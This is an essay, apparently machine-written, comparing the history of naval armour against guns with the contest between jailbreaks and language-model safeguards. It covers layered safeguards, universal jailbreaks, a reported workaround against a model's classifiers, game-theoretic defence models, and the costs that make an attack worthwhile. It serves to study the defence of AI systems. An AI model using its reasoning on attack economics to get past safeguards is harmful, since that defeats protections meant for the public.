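# Armour against projectiles, 1859 to 1945, as a precedent for jailbreaks and AI safeguards

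## The two contests and the question that links them

Armour is material that a ship, a vehicle or a person carries to keep projectiles out. Its modern history begins in November 1859, when France launched the *Gloire*, the first ocean-going warship with iron plates over its sides. For the next eighty-odd years, navies and armies kept improving their armour while gunmakers kept improving what they fired at it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers have been building protection against jailbreaks since the early 2020s, and people have kept finding ways around it. Because this contest is so recent, the longer record of armour against projectiles may help show where it is heading.

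### What armour and projectiles have to do

A plate can stop a shot by bending and stretching to absorb the blow. It can also break the shot into fragments that scatter with little energy each, or deflect the shot if it strikes at an angle.

The projectile has to arrive in one piece with enough energy for its width. A shot of mass *m* moving at speed *v* carries energy ½*mv*². In a simple model of wrought iron, the shot punches a plug of metal out of the plate. The plug resists all round its rim, whose area grows with the diameter of the shot, *d*, and the thickness of the plate, *t*. The shot has to push the plug through a distance of about *t* as well, so thickness counts twice:

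½*mv*² ≈ *k* · *d* · *t*²

where *k* stands for the toughness of the metal. At a given diameter, then, a plate twice as thick takes four times the energy to pierce. That sounds good for the defender. But suppose the gunmaker doubles every dimension of the shot and keeps the speed the same. The shot now weighs eight times as much, carries eight times the energy, and pierces a plate twice as thick. Thicker iron therefore had an obvious answer in a bigger gun, for as long as someone could build the gun and a ship could carry it.

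All this assumes that the shot holds together, and in the 1850s it often did not. In 1858 a British officer, Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, watched French trials in which 50-pounder guns fired at iron plates from twenty metres. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011), a history of naval innovation between 1840 and 1890, quotes his report. Hollow shot went to dust, and solid shot smashed. Cast-steel shot also split, but it split the plates without getting through them. With the same class of gun at the same distance, the material of the shot decided how much damage the plate took.

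### From wooden hulls to iron plates

Wooden warships had stood up fairly well to solid iron balls, because crews could plug the holes, but an explosive shell could burst inside the timber and set it alight. Armies had used shells for centuries, but navies feared carrying them until a French artillery officer, Henri-Joseph Paixhans, argued in the 1820s for large guns that fired them at ships on a flat path. Paixhans expected the British to copy the weapon, so he also proposed metal armour for French ships. France began trials of the gun in 1824 and introduced it throughout the fleet in 1837, and Britain adopted it two years later.

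Armour took longer. France began firing at iron-faced wooden targets in 1833, but after tests in France and Britain, naval officers concluded that iron plating resisted shot no better than oak and threw worse splinters. In 1845 the French designer Dupuy de Lôme proposed a steam warship with a belt of laminated iron about 6½ inches thick, and the navy turned it down.

The Crimean War changed their minds. In November 1853 a Russian fleet firing shells destroyed a Turkish squadron at Sinope, on the Black Sea. The battle was weaker evidence for shells than its fame suggests, because the Russians had ships of the line against frigates and smaller vessels and would probably have won with solid shot. But it impressed the French emperor, Napoleon III, who persuaded his navy and his British allies that wooden ships ran too great a risk against Russian forts. France built floating batteries, which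 were slow armoured gun platforms, to attack the forts instead. Three joined the bombardment of the fort at Kinburn in October 1855. Shells hit their four-inch wrought-iron armour many times without doing appreciable damage, and their guns helped to silence the fort.

In 1857 a French naval commission, citing the growing power of rifled guns, announced an end to work on wooden warships. France then built the armoured *Gloire*. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design, at first played down the ship and predicted that better gunnery would defeat iron sides, but he later changed his mind and asked for armoured ships "without a moment's delay". Britain responded with HMS *Warrior*, which the Royal Navy commissioned in 1861. It was nearly twice the size of the *Gloire* and had an iron hull, while the French ship had a wooden hull under its plates. Both carried about 4½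 inches of armour. Breemer dates what he calls the Great Race from this exchange and describes it as two simultaneous contests, one between France and Britain and the other between guns and armour.

### How a language model refuses, and how people get round it

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, which includes a good deal of chemistry, biology and computer security. Without further training, it would help with a harmful request about as readily as with a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they give the model many example requests and reward it for declining the harmful ones, so that refusal becomes the likely response to such requests. This generally leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a jailbreak is an input that causes the trained refusal to fail.

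Newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably than older ones did. But Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the research on jailbreaks, warn that a model that refuses every such request may still comply when someone tries to trick it. They catalogue 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. They also separate jailbreaks from prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past a safety rule, not if it merely diverts the model from its user's task.

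Since a habit can fail, developers put other protection around it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses the word safeguards for such measures, which it defines in AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical steps to prevent users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. In common use the word also covers what a company does about the users themselves. The usual layers are these:

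- Safety training, inside the model.
- Classifiers, which are separate and smaller AI systems that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what they judge harmful.
- Monitoring, in which the company searches past conversations for patterns of misuse.
- Bans. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company may disable an account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones.

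The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering "defence in depth". If one layer lets something through, another may catch it.

A harmless question shows how the layers work together. Suppose a user asks, "What is protein?" A classifier checks the question before the model answers, and it may check the answer too. If it finds nothing wrong, the user gets a basic explanation and monitoring finds nothing to flag. But in June 2026 a journalist put this question to Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, and got a different result. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the safeguards flagged the question as risky and passed it to a less capable model. Within days Fable 5 was answering it normally.

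The mistake was partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some that are probably innocent. The company calls this band of probably harmless requests a safety margin. A wider margin catches more misuse but also annoys more honest users.

The margin also affects what counts as a serious jailbreak. Some jailbreaks reach only the requests that the company blocked out of caution, and others unlock only one harmful behaviour. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies compares it to a recipe because it keeps producing accurate harmful help through all the steps of a long task, whereas a lesser jailbreak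 yields one offensive remark.

People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about a case. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround had opened the full hacking abilities of a more restricted model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, in which Fable 5 had found some software flaws and, in one case, written code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reported the view of the head of a cybersecurity company that the workaround was not a jailbreak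 at all. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder reading, but it gave a reason that others could check, which was that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration.

The episode was one full round of attack and defence. Researchers found a gap, and in about two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic expects more such rounds and says that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

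### The argument from precedent

Do contests like these settle, or does each improvement on one side prompt an improvement on the other? Researchers in machine-learning security had an answer before chatbots became popular. *Wild Patterns* (2017) states that security is an arms race and gives the example of email spam, where filter designers and spammers each adapt to what the other did last. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) applies the same idea to language models and finds that defenders mostly react, blocking one known attack with no assurance that others do not remain.

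Some of this pessimism may come from how researchers view defence work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that they tend to treat a new attack as a discovery about how a system works, and a new defence, even an effective one, as a temporary repair. If so, the published record will make defence look more hopeless than it is. The measurements are mixed. Davies reported that the institute's testers had broken every model they tried, though one took over seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a model six months older. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tried to break four leading models and succeeded with two, for under $300 each, according to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

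Spam and software security are poor guides to how such a contest ends, because neither has ended. Armour against projectiles at least ran long enough, through enough generations of equipment, for its course to be visible. Using it as a precedent for jailbreaks takes an argument with three premises:

1. Between 1859 and 1945 the contest between armour and projectiles had a certain outcome.
2. Certain features of that contest caused the outcome.
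3. The contest between jailbreaks and safeguards has the same features.

The armour precedent gives reason to expect a similar outcome for jailbreaks if all three hold, but not if any of them fails. In that case, the outcome might still be similar for some other reason.

The claim about causes is the hardest to establish, because the armour contest happened only once. Several things might have driven it, including national rivalry and the fact that a bigger gun could counter thicker iron. Breemer attributes much of it to technological opportunity, with navies building what engineers had newly made possible, often without a clear idea of what the ships were for. These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If the race depended on two hostile navies each buying both guns and plates, it would be a weak precedent for jailbreaks, where the attackers and the defenders are mostly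 different people. It would be a much better precedent if it depended on attackers being able to practise against a copy of the defence, since anyone with an account can practise on a public model.

The two contests are superficially alike. Protection has a drawback in both, since armour adds weight to a ship and safeguards make a model refuse some harmless requests. Both kinds of defender also have a lot to cover, while an attacker needs only one way in. But the speed of repair differs greatly. Britain learned of the *Gloire* in 1858 and had the *Warrior* in commission in 1861, whereas Anthropic's new classifier took about two weeks.

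Even if armour is a poor analogy for AI safeguards, its history has a more modest use in testing general laws. People sometimes assert that attack always beats defence in the end, or that every such race goes on until one side wins. One well-documented exception would refute either claim, whether or not it resembles a chatbot.

Even the premise about the outcome depends on the date, and two early observers could each have called the matter settled but meant different things. An officer at Kinburn in 1855, having seen plates withstand shell after shell, could reasonably have reported that armour had won. Three years later, Claremont saw steel shot crack plates that it could not pierce, which looks more like a draw with the guns gaining.

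## What it would mean for attack and defence to settle

Judging whether attack and defence have settled takes a series of results, not a single battle, and a measure that can be tracked across them. For armour, the measure could be the thickness of plate that the best gun in service can pierce, divided by the thickness that the best-protected ships carry. For jailbreaks, it could be the money or hours of skilled work needed to find a universal jailbreak for a newly released model. Even with such a measure, five different outcomes could each be taken as an end to the contest.

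| Outcome | Definition | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed balance | Neither side gains by changing what it does while the other carries on as before. | Both sides stop changing their equipment or methods, though they are free and able to change them, and the results stay the same. |
| Matched growth | Both sides keep improving while the ratio between them stays within a band. | Attack and defence both get stronger over several generations, and the ratio keeps returning to the same range. |
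| Deterrence by cost | Attack stays possible but costs most attackers more than it is worth to them. | A working attack has a known price, people still want what it would get them, and few of them pay. |
| Agreed limit | A treaty, standard or law halts the contest, although technique would allow more. | Improvement stops at a figure written in the agreement and resumes if the agreement lapses. |
| Abandonment | Attackers find another way in, or defenders give up that kind of protection. | Spending on this attack or this protection falls while the wider conflict goes on. |

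Fixed balance and matched growth can look the same when only hits and penetrations are counted, because in both, a shot's chance of getting through stays about the same from one decade to the next. But a side that stops improving loses nothing in a fixed balance, whereas in matched growth, a navy that keeps its old plates for ten years will have armour that new guns can penetrate.

Plates might stop getting thicker because attack and defence had reached a fixed balance, because states had agreed on a limit, or because builders had given up on armour, so the halt alone is weak evidence for any one of these. To distinguish between them, a historian has to find out whether thicker plates were possible, whether a treaty constrained them (as naval treaties did after the First World War), and what the money was spent on instead.

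A defence can deter attackers by making an attack take more effort or money than it is worth to them. Whether this works depends on what the attackers want as well as on what they can do, so the same defence can deter hobbyists but not a government. Deterrence is also easy to confuse with lack of interest. If nobody jailbreaks a model to get help with some crime, beating the safeguards may take too much effort or money, or nobody may have wanted the help.

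A ratio that drifts steadily in one direction fits none of the five and means that one side is winning. Under matched growth, the ratio has settled but the levels keep rising, so the usual question of whether such contests settle or escalate is ambiguous.

### When an arms race levels off

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race follows the arms of two countries, *x* and *y*, over time:

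d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Each country adds arms in response to the other's arms (*k* and *l*), cuts back because its own are tiring and expensive to keep up (*a* and *b*), and adds or subtracts a constant amount according to its grievances (*g* and *h*). The race has a resting point, where neither side's arms are changing, at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*), with a matching expression for *y*. The two countries move towards this point from any starting position if *ab* is greater than *kl*, so that restraint outweighs reaction, and away from it if *ab* is smaller.

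A modest difference in how strongly the countries react can determine whether the race levels off. Suppose that *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* all equal 1 and that both countries start with no arms. If *k* and *l* are 0.9, each country's arms climb towards 1.9/0.19, which is 10. They reach 6.3 after ten units of time and 9.9 after fifty. If *k* and *l* are 1.1, the resting point is −10, which neither country can reach, and arms grow without limit. Each country has 17 after ten units of time and nearly 1,500 after fifty.

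The second case is an example of matched growth, although mathematicians call it unstable. Both countries always have the same amount of arms, so the ratio between them stays at 1. If one country reacts more strongly than the other, the ratio still steadies over time, approaching √(*k*/*l*) when *a* = *b*.

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his figures. The combined budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase was almost exactly proportional to the amount by which the total exceeded £195 million. In his model, that makes the race unstable. The fit is impressive, but it rests on only four data points.

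Whether the race levels off also depends on what each country reacts to. If each responds to the gap between the other side's arms and its own, so that *k*(*y* − *x*) replaces *ky*, the race always levels off as long as arms are a burden to their owner. With the same reaction strength of 1.1 that produced the runaway, both countries now stop at 1. Richardson rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do occur, though he thought such rivalry had some effect.

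Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that exponential growth can also come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry, or from both countries responding to a third. Smith reports that most surveys of the statistical work have found only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow such equations between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern then broke down at about the time both went nuclear. So rising curves for guns and plates would not prove that either caused the other.

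The model can be extended to contests between unlike things. Smith mentions the historical race between castle design and the siege trains that attacked them, which resembles the one between plates and guns. He also describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator about weapons with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. Such a race can have more than one resting point, and arms control might move it from a high one to a low one. The weaker side also has a reason to switch to another weapon. Richardson's own equations include neither this route to an agreed limit nor this route to abandonment.

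### Races between species

Biologists study contests that have run for much longer. *Arms races between and within species*, a 1979 paper by Dawkins and Krebs, describes how an adaptation in predators can prompt a counter-adaptation in their prey, and so on in a runaway escalation. It also uses the "life-dinner principle" to explain why one side might pull ahead. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while the fox loses only a meal, so natural selection acts more strongly on rabbits.

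The idea of matched growth is older in biology. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen published fossil evidence that the probability of extinction within a group of organisms stays roughly constant through time, rather than falling as the group adapts. He explained this by interactions among species, an idea he named the Red Queen hypothesis (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). Under this hypothesis, a species has to keep adapting just to keep its chances of survival from falling, because its enemies keep evolving too.

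Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, note that other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence. They keep the broader idea but separate three patterns within it:

- In escalation, both sides push a trait such as toxicity and resistance to it ever higher.
- In fluctuation, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common, rare types then do better and become common, and the cycle repeats without either side getting stronger.
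- In a chase, the victim keeps changing in new directions and the exploiter follows.

Escalation can give way to fluctuation. In a laboratory experiment on bacteria and a virus that infects them, resistance and infectivity both rose for a long time, then stopped. After that, the types of bacteria and virus kept changing but got no stronger. This seems to have happened because resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the types fluctuated from the beginning.

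All three patterns produce a steady supply of new attacks and defences, so a long catalogue of jailbreaks and defences against them, such as the one Mia and colleagues compiled, is no evidence of escalation. Evidence of escalation would have to show a change in the effort or resources needed to succeed.

Endless mutual adaptation may not be the normal result either. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled a simple evolutionary game with three species and found such adaptation in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. Goodman and Ewald (2021), in *The evolution of barriers to exploitation*, argue that a race can halt, at least for a time, when the defender has a barrier that blocks exploitation altogether, as opposed to a restraint, which only impedes it. A restraint can still deter attackers if it impedes them so much that attacking isn't worth the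 effort or expense.

### When both sides spend more

People often express the balance between attack and defence as one number. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio might change as both sides spend more, so $6 million might not be just enough to beat a $2 million defence. In their example, attackers can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so a defender who pays for the whole length gets much more than twice the protection.

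In their theory, more spending on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their models concerns flaws in software. Suppose that a program has ten flaws, that each side finds them at random at a rate of one per unit of effort, and that an attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If both sides put in effort *E*, the attacker can expect to have *E*(10 − *E*)/10 usable flaws. That comes to 0.9 when *E* is 1, 2.5 when *E* is 5, 0.9 when *E* is 9, and none when *E* is 10. At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so extra searching by both gives the attacker more to use, but at high effort the defender finds nearly all the flaws, so extra searching leaves the attacker with fewer.

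Their model of a ground invasion is similar. The attacker masses troops at a few points, and the defender, who doesn't know which, needs enough troops to hold every possible point. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have had a better chance in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources. Cost was a significant reason the Maginot Line, a line of French fortifications, did not extend along the Belgian border, and the Germans took advantage of the gap.

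The defender does well in these models because they assume a limited number of ways to attack. The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. Neither assumption is safe for language models. Nobody can list all the inputs that might work as jailbreaks, and each new model may have weaknesses that the last one lacked. Only measurement can therefore show whether more spending by everyone favours safeguards. But the theory shows that equal growth in spending does not prove matched growth, since the attacker's results can rise or fall while the ratio of spending stays the same.

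### Why it matters who chooses first

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas game theory deals with players who do. In the simplest games, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. A fixed balance in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first, and the other sees the commitment before choosing. The player who commits should judge each option by the worst the other could do in reply.

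Releasing a language model is more like a Stackelberg game. The developer chooses the safeguards, and anyone with an account can then try one input after another against them. The fit is imperfect because attackers usually see only the responses, not how the classifiers work. Developers can also move again, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5, so it would be more accurate to describe a series of Stackelberg games, with a new one starting at each update.

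The most exact results about equilibrium concern adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) studies a game in which the defender draws a boundary between two classes and the attacker may move each input by a limited distance. If there is no penalty for moving inputs, a trivial equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, even where this achieves nothing, and the defender has no useful reply.

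The equilibrium disappears once the attacker is penalised even slightly, whether for each input moved or for the distance. The attacker then moves only the inputs that are close enough to cross the boundary. Their new positions are predictable, so the defender can do better by redrawing the boundary to catch them. But other inputs are close to the new boundary, so the attacker changes the attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in this game. In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on attacks found against it so that they stop working. After any round of this training, a different attack will be the best one. In one of their illustrations, the training stops five attacks but makes four others possible.

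The order of play also provably matters. An attack built to work on an unknown classifier is always weaker than one built for a known classifier, so committing first is a disadvantage.

This result applies to defenders who can draw the boundary almost anywhere. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) reports that some earlier studies found, under certain conditions, a single equilibrium in which each side makes a fixed choice, but those studies had restricted the classifier to particular forms.

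The result changes if both sides can choose at random. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) study this case, with no penalty for attacking, in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. They prove that committing first is then no longer a disadvantage, and that the game always has approximate equilibria, in which the defender can get as close as desired to the best possible result. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender mixes a finite number of classifiers, and under some broader mathematical conditions.

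In their example, half of the inputs are blue and sit at 0 on a line. The other half are red, split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels everything left of −½ red and the rest blue, and another labels everything right of +½ red and the rest blue. Without an attacker, each mislabels a quarter of the inputs, because it misses one red group. Against an attacker who knows which classifier is in use, each mislabels every input.

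Now suppose the defender tosses a coin to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still hide every red input by moving it to 0. But a blue input has to go either left or right, and the attacker will guess the wrong side half the time, so the error rate falls from 100% to 75%. If the attacker always moved blue inputs to the right, the defender could always use the left-hand classifier, which would bring errors down to 50%. So the attacker has to toss a coin too, and then neither side can gain by changing.

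An error rate of 75% still counts as an equilibrium, though a terrible one. Gains in practice have also been partial. On a standard set of small images, a random mixture by Pinot and colleagues classified 55% correctly under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, but lost three points of accuracy on unaltered images. Meunier and colleagues improved on adversarial training by a little over one point.

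Jailbreaks pose two further problems for these results. The theorems assume a limit on how far an attacker can change an input, but a jailbreak can be any text. An attacker can also retry after failing. If a randomised defence gives each attempt an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 97%. Randomising helps much more if the attacker loses something, such as an account, when an attempt fails.

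### A Stackelberg model of jailbreaking

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) apply this kind of theory to jailbreaks. They treat a conversation as a game in which the defender commits to a response and the attacker sees it before writing the next message. The full game is far too large to solve, so they define a "local equilibrium". After a message fails to jailbreak the model, the conversation is in local equilibrium if similar messages that the attacker might have sent have an average success rate below some small tolerance, *ε*. The defence they propose simulates likely next attacks and blocks any message that closely resembles one that has worked.

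The definition is weak because it uses an average. In an ordinary equilibrium, even the attacker's best alternative must be no improvement. Suppose one in a hundred similar messages works. The average success rate is 1%, which meets the condition if *ε* is 5%, but an attacker who tries all hundred will get through. The condition also doesn't cover dissimilar messages, which an attacker is free to try.

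The payoffs also omit any penalty for blocking harmless messages. The defender loses a point only for a jailbreak, so a model that refused everything would play this game perfectly. Han and Zhu infer that their defence is well targeted because only about ten simulated threats per run triggered blocks, but they report no measurements on harmless requests.

Han and Zhu's experiments support the claim that the defence makes jailbreaks rarer, but they don't show an equilibrium in the usual sense. Against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two automated attackers averaged 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it. Against Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the average fell less, from 33.8 to 27.2 over 100 rounds. Han and Zhu write that attackers get diminishing returns against the defence. But the stronger attacker's successes against the defended DeepSeek-V3 rose from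 5.0 to 17.7 and then to 39.4 as the budget rose from 50 rounds to 100 and then 200, so each doubling of the budget more than doubled the successes. Only the weaker attacker showed slightly diminishing returns.

### When an attack is not worth its price

Deterrence by cost requires less of a defence than a fixed balance does. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost of the attempt. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is the cost per attempt divided by the chance of success.

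Suppose one harmful answer is worth $1,000 to an attacker. At first, each attempt costs $5 of the attacker's time and has a 2% chance of success.

| Situation | Chance of success | Cost per attempt | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safeguards | 2% | $5 | $250 |
| Better safeguards | 0.2% | $5 | $2,500 |
| Better safeguards, automated attack | 0.2% | $0.50 | $250 |
| Better safeguards, automated attack, bans | 0.2% | about $4.50 | about $2,250 |

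Better safeguards deter this attacker, although one attempt in 500 still works. They would not deter someone who valued the answer at $50,000. Automation then makes the attack worthwhile again, even though the safeguards are as good as before. In the last row, each failure carries a 10% chance of losing an account that costs $40 to replace. This adds about $4 to the average cost of an attempt, which makes the attack unprofitable again.

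*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) formalises this reasoning as a game in which the attacker is indifferent between attacking and holding back at one success rate. An equilibrium in which both sides randomise exists only when the costs and success rates fall within certain limits. Outside those limits, the equilibrium can be for the attacker always to attack.

The sums in the table assume that an attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt and gets only one answer from a successful one. The second assumption is wrong for a universal jailbreak. If one cost $2,500 to find and gave 100 answers before the developer blocked it, each answer would have cost $25. Someone who valued the answers at only $30 each would still profit, and anyone who got the technique from a friend would pay almost nothing.

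## Ship armour against guns, 1859 to 1914

In the half-century after the *Gloire*, navies replaced wrought-iron armour with steel, and then with steel that had a hardened face. Gunmakers went from cast-iron shot to forged steel shells with soft caps on their points. Navies and manufacturers kept testing shells against plates on proving grounds, so we have figures for both shells and armour at most stages and can check whether the ratio between them settled.

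### Thicker iron against bigger guns

Wrought iron suited the first ironclads because it was ductile, so a blow tended to dent it rather than crack it. Cast iron was harder but gave less protection for the same weight. Gordon Smith's *Introduction to the Development of Warship Armour*, which reprints a chapter of the US Navy's gunnery manual of 1937, adds that a single plate always gave more protection than several thin ones of the same total weight. This would follow if the energy needed to pierce a plate rises with the square of its thickness. A four-inch plate would then take 16 units of energy to pierce, while two separate two-inch plates would take 4 each, or 8 altogether.

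British tests in 1865 supported the square law. According to Appletons' *Armor* (1880), an encyclopaedia article for engineers, the energy that steel shot needed to pierce iron plate rose nearly as the square of the plate's thickness. The article also reports that shot of the same diameter and energy pierced iron equally well whether heavy and slow or light and fast.

The same law shows why sloping armour helps. To pierce an upright 4½-inch plate, a shot needed 28 foot-tons of energy for each inch of its circumference (a foot-ton is the energy that lifts one ton by one foot). If the plate leaned back to 38° from the ground, the shot had to travel 1.6 times as far through the iron, so the calculated energy rose to 74 foot-tons. In a test, a shot with 53 foot-tons cracked such a plate but didn't get through.

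Gunmakers increased the energy of the shot and also made it harder. Rifling, the spiral grooves inside a barrel, spins a projectile so that it flies point first. This let gunmakers make projectiles longer, and so heavier for their width. From the late 1860s, guns also fired Palliser shot, which had iron points cast in cold metal moulds. The chill made the points brittle but very hard, so they could pierce wrought iron without breaking up as the shot in Claremont's report had. But Breemer writes that sinking a ship still depended mainly on "racking", or landing heavy blows until the armour caved in.

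Shipbuilders responded by thickening the armour, from 4½ inches in 1861 to six or seven by 1865, nine by 1870 and 14 or more by the end of the 1870s. HMS *Inflexible*, which Britain began building in 1874, had 24 inches of iron over the central part of its hull.

Armour could not keep getting thicker at this rate for much longer, and several experts concluded that it had no future. In 1873 the French naval engineer P. Dislère counted 318 ironclads in the world. He calculated that stopping a shell from a 12-inch gun at 2,000 yards took at least 12 inches of iron, and only 54 of the ships had that much. Designers were already working on guns that could pierce 20 inches. Dislère called the weight used for protection a complete waste and expected armour to disappear from the sides of warships. His colleague Marchal predicted in 1876 that armour would soon make up half of a ship's displacement.

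A British Admiralty committee had looked at the same trend in 1871. It thought the time was near when "the gun will assert a final definitive superiority", but it still wanted armour on the most important ships. It argued that an armoured ship could pierce an unarmoured one while staying far enough away to be safe itself. Armour that the best guns could pierce was still worth having against weaker guns and shots from farther away. The committee was willing to leave cruisers unarmoured.

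### Steel at Spezia

In 1876 the Italian navy held a trial at Spezia with a 100-ton gun to choose armour for two new battleships, the *Duilio* and the *Dandolo*. *A big gun*, a newspaper report, gives the shot's weight as nearly 2,000 pounds and its speed as 1,337 to 1,504 feet per second.

The main targets were plates 22 inches thick. The British firm Cammell and the French firm Marrel supplied wrought iron plates, and the French firm Schneider supplied mild steel ones. Other targets had two thinner plates with timber between them, such as 12 inches of iron in front and 10 behind. All the targets had timber backing, an inner iron skin and framing like that of the real ships. The testers fired the 100-ton gun, whose shot struck with about 550 foot-tons of energy per inch of circumference, and smaller guns, whose shot struck with 170 to 230.

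Its shot went right through the 22-inch iron but not through the steel. One steel plate stopped the shot after taking three hits from smaller guns, when only a fragment of the plate was still hanging from its backing.

The article in Appletons attributes the difference to how the metals were made. Makers formed thick iron plates by welding layers together, and the pointed shot wedged the fibres apart and broke the welds. Steel was uniform and had no layers to separate, so the shot's point broke instead. But the shock spread through the whole steel plate and cracked it in several directions, whereas soft iron took the blow at the point of impact. Buyers therefore had to choose between iron that stayed in one piece but let the shot through and steel that stopped the shot but broke up.

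Both forecasts that armour would disappear assumed that the defender could strengthen armour only by adding more iron. Steel made each inch of armour stronger, and for the next twenty years most of the improvement came from better metal.

### Compound armour and forged steel shells

British manufacturers tried to combine the two metals by putting a hard steel face on a tough iron back. In an early test at Portsmouth in 1877, the Admiralty fired 250-pound Palliser shot at experimental plates from a gun 30 feet away. The shot easily pierced a plate with four inches of steel over five of iron. A sandwich of iron, steel and iron also failed.

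Two better methods followed. Cammell cast molten steel onto a hot iron plate, and a rival process joined an iron back to a separate steel face by pouring molten steel between them. According to the 1937 manual, 10 inches of all-steel or good compound armour resisted as much energy as 12.6 inches of iron. An armour's figure of merit is the number of inches of wrought iron that stop the same shot as one inch of that armour, so the figure for both was about 1.26.

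Palliser shot had brittle points that tended to shatter on the hard face of a compound plate. Forged steel shells were tougher and could hold together long enough to break the face. The French began testing steel shells in the early 1870s and the British in 1884.

In September 1890 the US Navy compared three kinds of plate at its proving ground at Annapolis, Maryland. Rear Admiral Charles O'Neil's account in Marine Review's *Evolution of Armor Plate* (1900) describes a compound plate from Cammell and two plates from Schneider, one of plain steel and one of steel with a little nickel. Each plate was eight feet by six, about 10½ inches thick, and backed by thick oak. A 6-inch gun fired a 100-pound shell at each corner at 2,075 feet per second, and then an 8-inch gun fired a 210-pound shell at the centre at 1,850 feet per second.

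| Plate | Result |
|---|---|
| Compound | All five shells went through, and the 6-inch gun alone practically destroyed the plate |
| Plain steel | Stopped all five shells, but the 8-inch shell cracked it badly |
| Nickel steel | Stopped all five shells and did not crack |

A French report reprinted in Scientific American Supplement's *The Experiments At The Annapolis Proving Grounds* is hardly neutral, since it celebrates the result as a triumph of French industry, but it ranks the plates in the same order as the American account. Its measurements make the result look slightly better for nickel steel. They put the compound plate at 11 inches thick and the plain steel plate at 10¾, which makes the winning nickel-steel plate the thinnest of the three. The muzzle of the gun was only 28 feet from the plates.

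The trial showed that nickel made steel tough enough to stop a shell without cracking, so designers no longer faced the choice seen at Spezia, at least for shells of this size. The United States adopted nickel steel, with a figure of merit of about 1.3, and compound armour soon disappeared.

### Hard faces without a join

Compound armour had a weak point where the steel met the iron. The American inventor Hayward Augustus Harvey avoided this by hardening one side of a single steel plate. He packed its face in charcoal and kept it extremely hot, for two or three weeks in the later version of the process. Carbon soaked into the outer inch, raising its carbon content from about 0.2% to about 1%. He then chilled the plate with cold water, which made the face very hard while the back stayed tough.

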